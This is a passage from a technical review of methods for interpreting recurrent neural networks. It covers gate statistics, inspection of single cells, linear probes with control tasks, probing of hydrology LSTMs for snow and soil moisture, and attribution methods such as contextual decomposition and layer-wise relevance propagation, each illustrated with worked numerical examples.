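In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) warn against inferring from a high average forget gate that a network is preserving its memory. They study how gated networks learn to remember over long gaps. In the simplest version of their task, the network reads a sequence containing two informative symbols, each 0 or 1, among symbols that it should ignore. At the end, it must output whether the two informative symbols were the same.

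Fan and colleagues trained a GRU on sequences of 100 symbols, with the two informative symbols always at opposite ends. Its accuracy on new sequences stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. They trained another GRU with both informative symbols among the last ten in 40% of the examples, and it reached 100% on new sequences with the symbols at opposite ends. This supports Karpathy and colleagues' suggestion that a quote cell can learn from short quotations and then work on long ones, although Fan and colleagues' networks were also trained on examples with the symbols far apart.

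Fan and colleagues recorded an LSTM's average forget-gate value during training. In a successful run, it rose for the symbols that the network should ignore, as expected if the network were learning to hold its memory. They point out that this average alone does not determine whether the state is preserved, because the input gate and the candidate also change the cell, and the output gate changes the hidden state.

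For example, a cell might hold 0.50 and have a forget gate of 0.95, an input gate of 0.90 and a candidate of 0.80. It keeps 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50) and adds 0.72 (0.90 × 0.80), so its value more than doubles to about 1.20 even though the forget gate is almost fully open.

Averaging forget gates over units can hide a loss, just as averaging over steps can. If nine units have forget gates of 0.99 and a tenth has one of 0.10, the average is about 0.90, but the tenth unit loses most of its contents in one step.

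For this reason, Fan and colleagues also measured how far the whole hidden state moved at each step. In the successful LSTM run, it moved less on symbols the network should ignore than on informative ones. They found the same contrast in a GRU. This is better evidence of selective memory than the gate average. However, their plots show individual runs, and they did not test whether this behaviour caused the success.

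The hidden state is an imperfect guide to an LSTM's memory, because the output gate can hide changes in the cell. Small changes can also add up over 100 steps. Checking whether an LSTM has kept a particular value requires following the cell state from the step where the network stored the value to the step where it is needed.

### Choosing which cells to show

The published examples are a small selection from much larger networks, and the researchers usually chose them because they looked meaningful.

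| Study | Units in the network | Single units described | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy and colleagues | several hundred | several | by eye |
| Radford and colleagues | 4,096 | 1 | large weight in a sentiment classifier |
| Wu and King | 256 | 1 | highest correlation with a chosen acoustic feature |
| Hupkes and colleagues | 15 | 4 | by eye |

Karpathy and colleagues do not report how many cells they inspected or what share they could interpret, and they judged the matches themselves. A few clear examples are enough to support their main claim, that readable cells exist in networks trained on real text, but not to estimate how much of the network is readable.

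A coloured passage also shows only a small sample of a cell's behaviour. A cell that switches on inside one quotation might miss others or switch on elsewhere. For a feature as well defined as quotation marks, a computer could check every quotation in the test text and report how often the cell responds correctly.

Searching through many cells can produce an impressive match. Wu and King compared all 256 cells with one acoustic feature that the network had to produce, and the best cell had a correlation of 0.9. The highest of 256 correlations will usually be much higher than a typical one. Some cells should follow this feature anyway, because the network computes its output from them.

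Hupkes and colleagues could display all 15 units at once, but even this small network was hard to read. Two units changed sharply whenever the calculation switched between adding and subtracting. One had a clear effect on the answer, while the other had almost no weight in the output layer. A third unit responded to minus signs but seemed to have other functions too, and a fourth might have tracked how far a minus sign applied. Hupkes and colleagues compared this inspection to looking for a needle in a haystack, and turned to probes trained on the same states.

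A study can avoid hand-picking cells by measuring them all in the same way. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, isolated each cell of a trained LSTM and fed it simple test signals, such as a sudden jump from 0 to 1. They then ranked the cells by how strongly and how quickly they responded. In a 64-cell network that read images of digits one pixel at a time, the cells ranked as fast also reacted sooner when the whole network read a 6.

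This method covers every cell, but it measures each cell's speed and strength rather than what the cell represents. An isolated cell also receives nothing from the other cells, so it may behave differently inside the network.

Examining every cell individually would still miss information spread across several cells. Suppose one cell stores the sum of two quantities and another stores their difference. Neither cell alone tracks either quantity, but adding the two values gives twice the first quantity, and subtracting the difference from the sum gives twice the second.

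## Training probes to decode the states

A researcher who suspects that information is spread over several cells can train a second, much simpler model, called a probe, to combine their values.

### Building a probe

1. Run the trained network on many sequences, leaving its weights alone, and record its state after every item.
2. Label each recorded state with the value that the property has at that step, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks.
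3. Fit a simple model that predicts the label from the state. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds the results to a constant.
4. Test the probe on states from sequences it was not fitted to.

A probe gives an accuracy or a correlation over the whole test set, which is easier to check than a handful of passages coloured by a cell's activation. The sentiment classifiers that Radford and colleagues fitted to their network's final cell states were probes. Every state needs a label, so probing can only find properties that someone thought to look for.

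### Two ways to do nested arithmetic

Hupkes and colleagues used probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers, to find out how GRUs evaluate arithmetic expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The numbers ranged from −10 to 10, and the only operators were plus and minus. They trained 20 GRUs on 15,000 expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers, then tested them on expressions with up to nine numbers (33 symbols). Most of the GRUs performed well on lengths they had not been trained on, though their errors grew slowly as the expressions got longer.

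A GRU reads the symbols from left to right, so it has to deal with brackets before it knows what they contain. Hupkes and colleagues considered two strategies:

- **Recursive.** At each opening bracket, store the result so far and start again from 0. At the closing bracket, combine the bracket's value with the stored result.
- **Cumulative.** Keep one running total for the whole expression and add or subtract each number as soon as it arrives. This requires remembering the current mode (adding or subtracting) and the earlier modes to return to when brackets close, but no earlier results.

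Both strategies give the right answer, so the network's output can't distinguish them. They differ in what the memory should contain along the way:

| Read so far | Recursive: value in the current bracket | Cumulative: running total | Last number was |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | 5 | added |
| (5 − ((2 | 2 | 3 | subtracted |
| (5 − ((2 − 3 | −1 | 6 | added |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7 | 6 | −1 | subtracted |
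| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) | −1 | −1 | |

The 3 is added because it follows two minus signs, one outside the bracket and one inside.

Hupkes and colleagues trained two linear probes on the 15-unit hidden state of their best GRU, one to predict the recursive values and the other to predict the cumulative values. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predicted values correlated with the correct ones at 0.52 for the recursive strategy and 0.95 for the cumulative one. A third probe predicted the mode with 98% to 100% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% on those with nine.

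This is good evidence against the recursive strategy. The two sets of values coincide at some steps, as in the first and last rows of the table, so the 0.52 doesn't mean that the network was half recursive.

The cumulative strategy was not a perfect match either. The running total should stay the same while the network reads a bracket or an operator, but the probe's prediction changed at every symbol, as if the network integrated each number gradually. The probes also did badly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). These should be easy for the cumulative strategy, which never has to return to an earlier mode on them. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on these expressions, so the probes may have failed because the network was no longer computing the total correctly.

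In 2019, Wang and colleagues objected that tasks like this one can't properly verify a strategy because they produce too many different intermediate results, with too few examples of each. In their version, every intermediate result is a single digit from 0 to 9.

### Snow and soil water in river-flow networks

Hydrologists use LSTMs to predict a river's flow from the weather. This is a useful test case because the flow can depend on weather from months earlier. Snow that falls in December may not reach the river until May, so a network that predicts the flow well should need to keep some record of the snow.

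Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a separate 10-unit LSTM for each of two American basins, one snowy and one without snow. Each network took 365 days of weather as input and predicted the flow on the last day. The researchers then compared each cell's state with the amount of water stored in snow, the upper soil and the ground.

Several cells correlated above 0.5 with at least one of these stores. In the snowy basin, the value of the cell that best matched the snow began to rise in October 1999 as temperatures fell, and dropped when temperatures rose again. Kratzert and colleagues could not explain why the cells followed groundwater more closely in the snow-free basin, where groundwater supplies a smaller share of the flow (44%, against 66% in the snowy basin).

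The snow and soil figures came from an established hydrological model, not from measurements. Kratzert and colleagues call this far from optimal, but they expected the hydrological model to get at least the trends right.

An LSTM need not give each water store its own cell, so Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) probed all the cells together in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues (2024) note in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems* that conventional basin models track about two to six stores, whereas river-flow LSTMs often have between 20 and 365 cells.

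They trained one 64-cell LSTM on 669 catchments in Great Britain. Its inputs were rainfall, temperature, potential evaporation and 21 fixed facts about each catchment, and it never received data on soil moisture or snow depth. For each soil layer, they fitted one linear probe to the cell states from all the catchments. Each probe had only 65 adjustable numbers (64 weights and a constant), too few to memorise much about individual catchments.

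The targets came from ERA5-Land, a global dataset of soil moisture, snow and other land variables calculated by feeding weather data through a model of the land surface. The table gives median correlations across catchments. The last three columns come from separate control experiments, so the unaltered figures differ slightly from the main results.

| Soil depth | Main result | Unaltered | States from another catchment | States shifted by 180 days |
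|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Swapping catchments had a limited effect on the correlations because soils across Britain tend to get wet and dry out together. The time shift is the more informative control. Shifting the data by half a year inverts a seasonal cycle, and a linear probe fitted to the shifted data can correct for that by reversing the signs of its weights. If the cells had recorded only the time of year, the correlations would have barely changed. They fell a lot, especially in the upper layers, so the cells must also contain information about the weather of the particular year.

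For snow, the median correlation was 0.84 over the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, about 71%, not the 84% that Lees and colleagues report. When they fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, every weight shrank to zero and they detected no snow signal. The LSTM was the same in both cases, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing from the state.

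Lees and colleagues also used satellite estimates of soil moisture, and the median correlation fell to 0.64. That is less bad than it looks, because the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other. Neither directly measures the water in a catchment's soil, so the probes show that the LSTM's memory agrees with other models and estimates of soil water, which is a weaker result than agreement with the actual amount.

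### Newer river studies

*NeuralHydrology* and the British study both used ordinary LSTMs, whose cells have no units or physical meaning. The gates of a mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) divide up the incoming water, so that all of it must be stored, released or lost. González Planet and Juez (2026) studied four basins in the Pyrenees in *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*. They found cells in such a network that had correlations above 0.5 with independent snow data. Other cells that they matched with evaporation had a low correlation with it over time.

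Building the physical meaning into the cells does not guarantee that they behave as intended. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a mass-conserving network on a snowy watershed in Colorado, using only river flow as the target. The flow predictions were accurate, and the stored water rose and fell much like soil moisture. But the network released the winter's snow too early instead of holding it until spring.

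*NeuralHydrology*'s snow cell may also be less stable than it seems. In *The Unreliable Narrator*, Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026) retrained a river-flow LSTM under different versions of the supporting software. In one catchment, the quality of the flow predictions hardly changed (0.88 ± 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the cell states varied noticeably. They argue that researchers should check whether cell states are stable in this way before giving them a physical meaning.

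Two networks can store the same information in different combinations of cells, and a probe fitted separately to each would decode it from both. Such differences are therefore a bigger problem for naming single cells than for probes. Lees and colleagues report that their results held up when they retrained the LSTM from a different random start, though they did not test different software.

*Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) trains a new model to imitate a river-flow LSTM while passing its information through six numbers designed to be interpretable. This avoids having to search for meaningful cells. However, the six numbers describe the new model, and the original LSTM may store information differently.

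### When the probe does the work

The main objection to probes is that a powerful one can learn to compute the property it is meant to detect. If a network only stored the symbols of an arithmetic expression, a powerful probe could learn to do the arithmetic, and its high score would reflect its own ability instead of the network's. Hupkes and colleagues kept their probes linear for this reason.

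Lees and colleagues trained a linear probe that tracked changes in soil moisture but missed each catchment's average level. A probe with two hidden layers captured the averages much better, and they concluded that the LSTM already contained the information. But the LSTM's inputs included fixed facts about each catchment, so the stronger probe may have used the LSTM's state to identify the catchment and then output an average learned during the probe's own training.

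Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read text in both directions. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its state, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be an adverb. Because these tags are unrelated to English grammar or meaning, the probe has to memorise them word by word.

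They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A probe with high selectivity does well on the real task but memorises poorly. The table gives results for ELMo's first LSTM layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

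The first two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could learn almost any set of tags, so its extra 0.1 points are not evidence about ELMo. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the usual way to constrain a probe, did not help.

Choosing between a simpler and a larger probe is harder for more complex properties. On the task of finding the word that governs each word in a sentence, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and a simpler one scored 89.0%. The larger probe also scored 93.0% on a control task with random rules, so it could learn rules unrelated to grammar. Its extra 3.3 points on the grammatical task could come from grammatical information that the simpler probe was unable to extract, or from the larger probe learning the task itself.

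Hewitt and Liang also probed LSTM layers with random weights, which they fed with ELMo's trained word vectors.

| LSTM layer | Parts of speech, linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

The untrained LSTM had learned nothing about how words fit together, yet its accuracy was only 0.3 points below that of ELMo's second layer. Its states carried enough information about each word for the probe to work out the parts of speech. The second layer's higher selectivity suggests that it encodes parts of speech in a way that depends less on recognising individual words, even though the two accuracies are almost the same.

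Low selectivity can mean either that the probe is powerful or that the state makes words easy to identify. A random tag depends only on the word, so any state that identifies the word also contains the information needed to predict the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

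An untrained network would have been a useful control for the river studies too. Soil moisture is roughly a fading record of past rain. An LSTM with random weights also keeps a fading record of its inputs, so a probe might partly decode soil moisture from its states. The two controls Lees and colleagues ran don't rule this out, because both used states from the trained network.

### Cell state, hidden state or gates

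An LSTM offers several vectors to probe, and the choice affects what a probe can find.

The cell state c is the place to look for what the network has stored, which is why Lees and colleagues chose it. While a unit's output gate is at 0, no probe on its hidden value h can recover what the cell holds. Even with a gate of 0.01, cells holding 0.62 and −0.62 give hidden values of only about 0.0055 and −0.0055. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights, like the one in the British study, would probably not detect so small a difference.

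A partly open gate also makes the cell value harder to decode from h. A cell value of 0.62 with a half-open gate produces almost the same hidden value as a cell value of 0.28 with a fully open one. If the gate changes from step to step, a linear probe on h may do badly even though the cell has stored the quantity accurately.

A property that a probe can decode from the hidden state h is at least available to the rest of the network, whereas one that appears only in the cell state c may never reach it. Probing both vectors at the same step can show whether c contains information that is missing from h.

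*Decoding LSTM to Reveal Baseflow Contributions in Fractured and Sedimentary Mountain Basins* (2026) compares both vectors with groundwater flow in New Mexico. It associates h with rapid responses to rain and melting snow, and c with longer-term storage. That division is too simple, because the LSTM computes h from c at every step, and an open output gate passes both old and new content to h. The study found strong correlations between cell states and both shallow and deep groundwater flow, but the groundwater figures again came from a hydrological model, and the network's inputs included snow storage.

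In GRUs and MGUs, which have no separate cell state, a probe on h has access to everything the unit carries forward.

The network calculates each gate from the current input and the previous hidden state, so a gate cannot contain information that was missing from both. But probing a gate can show which information is associated with keeping, writing or revealing something. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that in a river model, the forget gate could make the network lose stored water faster in summer than in winter, and the input gate could admit less of the same rainfall when plants are taking up more water. These are analogies, but a researcher could turn them into labels for a probe.

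Gates are also harder to probe fairly. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the output layer takes the hidden state as direct input, which makes a linear probe a reasonable choice for the hidden state. A gate affects the network only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function, so a probe may need to be nonlinear too, and then it might pick up features that the network does not use. They left the gates of their arithmetic GRU unprobed. Saturation adds another difficulty, because a gate can be almost exactly 1 for different reasons, and its value looks the same in each case.

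### Decoding is not evidence of use

Lees and colleagues conclude that their LSTM gets "the right results for physically plausible reasons". They argue that training shapes the cell states to reduce errors in the predicted flow, so whatever those states contain must be useful. But Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM carried plenty of decodable information about parts of speech, even though no training had put it there. A trained network can also carry information as a by-product of storing something else.

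The arithmetic study also leaves open whether the network uses what the probes decode. The probes found the running total in the hidden state, and the GRU needed something like it to answer correctly, so it plausibly used what they decoded. But a probe learns its own weights, and the network might rely on a different combination of the same 15 units that usually gives a similar value. Testing this requires changing the part of the state that the probe reads and checking whether the answer changes with it, as later work did when it used probes to correct a language model's mistakes.

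## Tracing a prediction back through the gates

A probe can show that an LSTM's memory contains certain information, but not which inputs it came from. Attribution methods divide a prediction into contributions from each input. For an LSTM, the cell's update equation gives an exact starting point for this division.

### The cell as a sum of past writes

Levy and colleagues based their ablations on the fact that an LSTM's cell state is a weighted sum. Call the input gate times the candidate the write. The cell state is then the sum of all past writes, each multiplied by every later forget gate. For one cell and three words:

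```
c₃ = f₃ f₂ (i₁ c̃₁) + f₃ (i₂ c̃₂) + (i₃ c̃₃)
```

Suppose the three writes are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.1, and the forget gate is 0.9 at the second word and 0.5 at the third.

| Word | Write | Later forget gates | Left in the cell at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | none | 0.10 |

The total is 0.36. Running the cell step by step gives the same answer: 0.8, then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, then 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.1 = 0.36.

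The same expansion works for a GRU or an MGU, but there the weights on the candidates cannot add up to more than 1. With the same retention factors, and a first step that overwrites the whole state, the three candidates have weights of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, so the state is a weighted average of them. Levy and colleagues point out that in an LSTM the weights can add up to as much as the sequence length.

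### What the sum leaves out

The sum is exact, but it treats the gate values as fixed. The network computes those values partly from its previous hidden state, so they also depend on earlier words.

Suppose the second word made the forget gate fall to 0.5 at the third. If the network had read a blank instead of the second word, the forget gates would have been 1 and 0.8, and the cell would have ended at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74 (assuming the third write stayed the same). The second word therefore lowered the cell by 0.38, but its term in the sum is only −0.10. The other 0.28 came from erasing part of what the first word wrote, which appears in the sum as a smaller contribution from the first word.

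What an LSTM adds to its cell state at each word has the same problem. The candidate and input gate also depend on the previous hidden state, so what the LSTM adds at the third word may depend heavily on the first two.

Levy and colleagues' ablations suggest that the candidate's share of this problem may be avoidable, because computing the candidate without the previous state did little harm. Each candidate then depends on one word, so the cell is a weighted sum of terms that each come from a single word. On question answering, this change moved the percentage of answers that matched exactly from 67.9% to 68.4% in one system and from 68.8% to 68.0% in another, whereas removing the gates lowered it to 62.9% and 56.4%.

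They compare the weights to attention, the explicit weighting of words in a transformer, and suggest plotting them the same way. But an LSTM has a separate weight for every cell, and a word's weight can only shrink as the network processes more words. The weights also still contain gates that depend on earlier words. A standard LSTM is trained with the extra dependence and may well use it.

### Scoring words by what remains

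Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, compared two ways of scoring a word. The cell-difference score measures how much the cell changed when the network read the word. The additive score uses the word's term in the unrolled sum. The tanh, the final output gate and the output weights then convert both into contributions to a particular answer.

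In the example above, ignoring the tanh, the cell differences are 0.8, −0.28 and −0.16, and the additive terms are 0.36, −0.10 and 0.10. The third word's cell difference is negative, even though the value added at that step was positive, because the forget gate halved the old content at the same step. Murdoch and Szlam found that cell differences gave noisier scores and many false positives.

One test of the scores turns consistently high-scoring phrases into rules. In questions about films, for example, "written by" followed by a name identifies the writer. A program then gives the answer attached to the highest-ranked phrase it finds in the text.

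| System | Film questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 80.1% |
| Rules from additive scores | 74.3% |
| Rules from cell differences | 69.4% |
| Rules from gradients | 57.4% |

This is decent evidence that the additive score picks out useful phrases, but weaker evidence about how the LSTM reached any one answer. Murdoch and Szlam say the rules approximate the LSTM with less than 6% error, but that figure is a difference in accuracy, and two systems with similar accuracy can disagree on many individual questions.

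The rules also fail where context matters. One reviewer calls a film's topic a great subject for a movie, then complains that Hollywood wasted it. The LSTM correctly classified the review as negative, while the rules classified it as positive because it contains "is a great".

### Contextual decomposition

A year later, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced a method that also splits the gates. *Beyond Word Importance* divides every cell state and hidden state into two parts. One part, β, comes from a chosen phrase alone. The other, γ, contains everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the rest of the text.

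1. **Divide each gate and candidate among its inputs.** The sigmoid and tanh are curved, so the effect of an input depends on which inputs came before it. The method averages over the possible orders. Take tanh(2 + 1) ≈ 0.995. The 2 adds 0.96 if it comes first and 0.23 if it comes second, so its share is 0.60. The 1 gets the remaining 0.40.
2. **Multiply out the products.** Suppose 0.3 of an input gate comes from the phrase and 0.2 from its context, while the candidate gets 0.5 from the phrase and 0.1 from the context. The write is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The phrase alone accounts for 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the interactions for 0.13 and the context alone for 0.02. So β gets 0.15, and γ gets the other 0.15. (Biases need a rule of their own, which this example ignores.)
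3. **Do the same for the old memory and the forget gate**, add the results to the new write, and continue to the next word.
4. **Multiply the final β by the output weights** to get the phrase's score.

The output gate stays whole. Murdoch and colleagues could have split it too, but found that this didn't improve the results.

The best-known example of contextual decomposition is the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a negative restaurant review. The older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

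They then looked for film reviews in which human labellers had given a long phrase the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They argued that a good method should give clearly different scores to the positive and negative phrases. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74 on a scale where 0 means no separation in the right direction and 1 means complete separation. The gradient method scored 0.61, leaving words out scored 0.58, and the additive score from 2017 got 0.

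One test compared each method's scores for single words with the weights of a simple classifier that ignores word order. Contextual decomposition had the highest correlation on the film reviews (0.76), but on the restaurant reviews the additive score had a higher correlation (0.56) than contextual decomposition (0.52).

Both tests assume that a phrase should keep its usual sentiment inside a longer text. But the LSTM might treat "favorite" as a bad sign after "used to be", in which case a negative score would be accurate. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object to both the word-order-free classifier and the phrase labels for this reason in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*.

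The split is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) explains that the method cannot calculate a word's exact effect on the output because words interact nonlinearly, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions introduces further error. The paper uses the leftover nonlinearity to measure how strongly two parts of a sentence depend on each other.

### Passing relevance backwards

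Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, whose relevance is set to its value. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit's value of 0.6 is the sum of contributions of 0.9 and −0.3, and its relevance is 0.3, its inputs receive relevances of 0.45 and −0.15. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small amounts that biases and a stabilising term absorb.

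That rule works for sums, but an LSTM also multiplies gates by other values, and there is no obvious way to divide a product between its factors. For example, if a gate of 0.5 multiplies a candidate of 0.8 to give 0.4, it is unclear how much of the 0.4 to attribute to the gate.

Leila Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the gate should receive none of the relevance and the other factor, which they call the signal, should receive all of it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons. First, the designers of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. Second, one can explain a product's value by asking what would have to change to make it zero. A sigmoid gate never quite reaches zero, so the signal has to. The nearest point where the product is zero keeps the gate as it is and sets the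 signal to zero, so the signal accounts for the whole difference.

*XNAP* (2020) explains this more simply by noting that the gate already sets how much of the signal gets through during the forward pass. A small gate value makes the product of gate and signal small, so there is less relevance to pass back.

In the three-word cell, where each candidate depends only on the current word, this rule gives the same shares as the unrolled sum, namely 0.36, −0.10 and 0.10. In a standard LSTM, the candidate also depends on the previous hidden state, so the rule passes some of the candidate's relevance back to that state. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) points out that relevance can therefore reach the previous cell state through both the current and the previous hidden state. LRP thus assigns relevance to earlier words for their effect on the candidates, but not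 for their effect on the gates.

### Arithmetic with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct attribution for most predictions, so Arras and colleagues built two tasks where it is clear. An LSTM with a single cell reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are in a separate input channel. It outputs the sum of those two numbers in one task and the first minus the second in the other. The relevance of the two numbers should follow their values, with a minus sign for the second in subtraction, and every other number should get zero relevance.

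They trained 50 LSTMs on each task, all with almost no error, and tested the attributions on 2,500 sequences. On addition, four methods had correlations above 0.999 with the correct values: LRP with the zero-gate rule, contextual decomposition, occlusion (setting an input to zero and recording the change in output) and gradient times input. Their results differed on subtraction.

| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal: 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal: −1) | Relevance on the two numbers |
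|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49.4% |
| LRP, gate gets half | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42.3% |
| LRP, gate gets a proportional share | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15.0% |

Subtraction, unlike addition, requires remembering the order of the numbers, so the LSTM has to use its gates. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates are hard to divide accurately among their inputs. Occlusion probably fails because the network was never trained on sequences with only one of the two numbers, so its output on them may not be meaningful.

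If a method can't explain a one-cell network that subtracts, it is hard to trust on a network with hundreds of cells. But a method that passes this test may still work less well on larger networks. Arras and colleagues report that LRP's results got worse when they gave the LSTM more cells, which suggests that the gates had started to store the numbers too.

### When the gate carries the message

A small game shows what the zero-gate rule can miss. A player moves left or right along a line to collect coins, which count only if the player already has a moneybag. All the reward comes at the end. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of moves, then used LRP to find the events that led to it.

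With the zero-gate rule, the coins received relevance and the moneybag received none. The LSTM had learned to record that the player had the moneybag and to use that record to open the input gate of a coin counter. The moneybag therefore affected the prediction only through a gate. When the researchers let some relevance flow through the gates, the moneybag received relevance too.

They demonstrate this on individual sequences, using an LSTM modified to make LRP easier. It had no forget or output gate, the inputs reached the cell only through the candidate, and the input gate depended only on the previous state. But the same failure occurs in any gated network, because this rule gives no relevance to a word whose only effect is to open or close a gate.

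The rule that gives the gate half the relevance fails at subtraction but finds the moneybag, while the rule that gives the gate none works for subtraction but misses the moneybag. Neither rule is right for every network, because whether a gate carries information depends on what it learned to do in training.

### Deleting words from reviews

Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on real text, using an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. When the LSTM had classified a sentence correctly, they removed the words with the most relevance for the correct class, which should make it fail. When it had been wrong, they removed the words with the least relevance for that class, which should help it classify the sentence correctly.

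In the table, a score of 0 means that a method of choosing which words to delete does no better than random choice. A score of 100 means that it does as well as choosing them by how much the predicted probability changes when zeros replace each word in the network's input.

| Method | Correct sentences, most relevant words removed | Wrong sentences, least relevant words removed |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 97 | 49 |
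| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient alone | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, gate gets a proportional share | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, gate gets half | −3 | 3 |

Contextual decomposition did almost as well as LRP here, though it had failed at subtraction. Word order may matter less in short film reviews, particularly to an LSTM that classified only 46.3% of full sentences correctly. LRP also takes less computation, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas contextual decomposition needs a separate pass for every word.

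The zero-gate rule also did well on a grammatical test. In Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018), *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, an LSTM predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, and a good explanation had to give the most relevance to the subject or to another noun of the predicted number. According to Arras and colleagues, LRP and a related method called DeepLIFT performed best, both using the zero-gate rule.

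### A less encouraging benchmark

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested attribution on 70 artificial datasets in which many quantities change at once, as in medical records. Each example had 50 features at 50 time steps, mostly noise. They marked its class by raising or lowering the values in a known region, such as a box in the middle. They applied ten attribution methods to LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers, compared the methods with a random ranking, and reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

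In their main test, which resembles word deletion, they replaced the features that a method ranked highest and measured how far accuracy fell. Deletion can make a network fail simply because the altered input is unlike anything in training, so they drew the replacement values from the same process that had generated the noise.

For the LSTM, the ten methods Ismail and colleagues tested, which included gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT, were not clearly better than the random ranking. Their conclusion that LSTMs are very hard to interpret whatever the method is too broad, because they did not test contextual decomposition or LRP with the zero-gate rule, both of which did much better than random deletion on the film reviews.

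Ismail and colleagues also found that, across the types of network, the attribution methods were fairly good at finding the right time steps but marked nearly every feature at those steps as important. An attribution that correctly picks out the hour when a patient's condition changed could still be useless for telling which measurement mattered. Scoring time steps first and features second improved the results but took much more computation.

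They also compared the rankings with the known regions and found that the methods causing the steepest falls in accuracy often matched those regions worst, so the word-deletion scores also call for caution. A large drop shows that the deleted words mattered to the network, but not that the method found all the words that mattered or ranked them correctly. The known regions are an imperfect standard too, since a network may need only part of a region to get the answer.

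### Checking what a quantum decoder has learned

Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025), in *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, used attribution to debug LSTMs they had trained for quantum error correction, where researchers know which combinations of inputs should matter. A quantum computer can protect one unit of information by spreading it over several physical qubits, seven in this case, and repeatedly measuring whether they still agree with one another in certain ways. The LSTM reads these measurements round by round and predicts whether an error has flipped the stored information.

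Some single faults spread to two qubits, and this code can't correct these faults from the ordinary measurements alone. An extra "flag" measurement gives warning of them. The LSTM has to learn which pairs of flag and ordinary measurements indicate such a fault.

Bödeker and colleagues scored each measurement by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that measurement is added to every possible combination of the others. Contextual decomposition uses the same kind of averaging inside each gate. The computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each additional input, so Bödeker and colleagues used an approximation. They also checked which measurements tended to be important together. The pairs that indicate a spreading fault stood out, as expected if the network had learned the rule.

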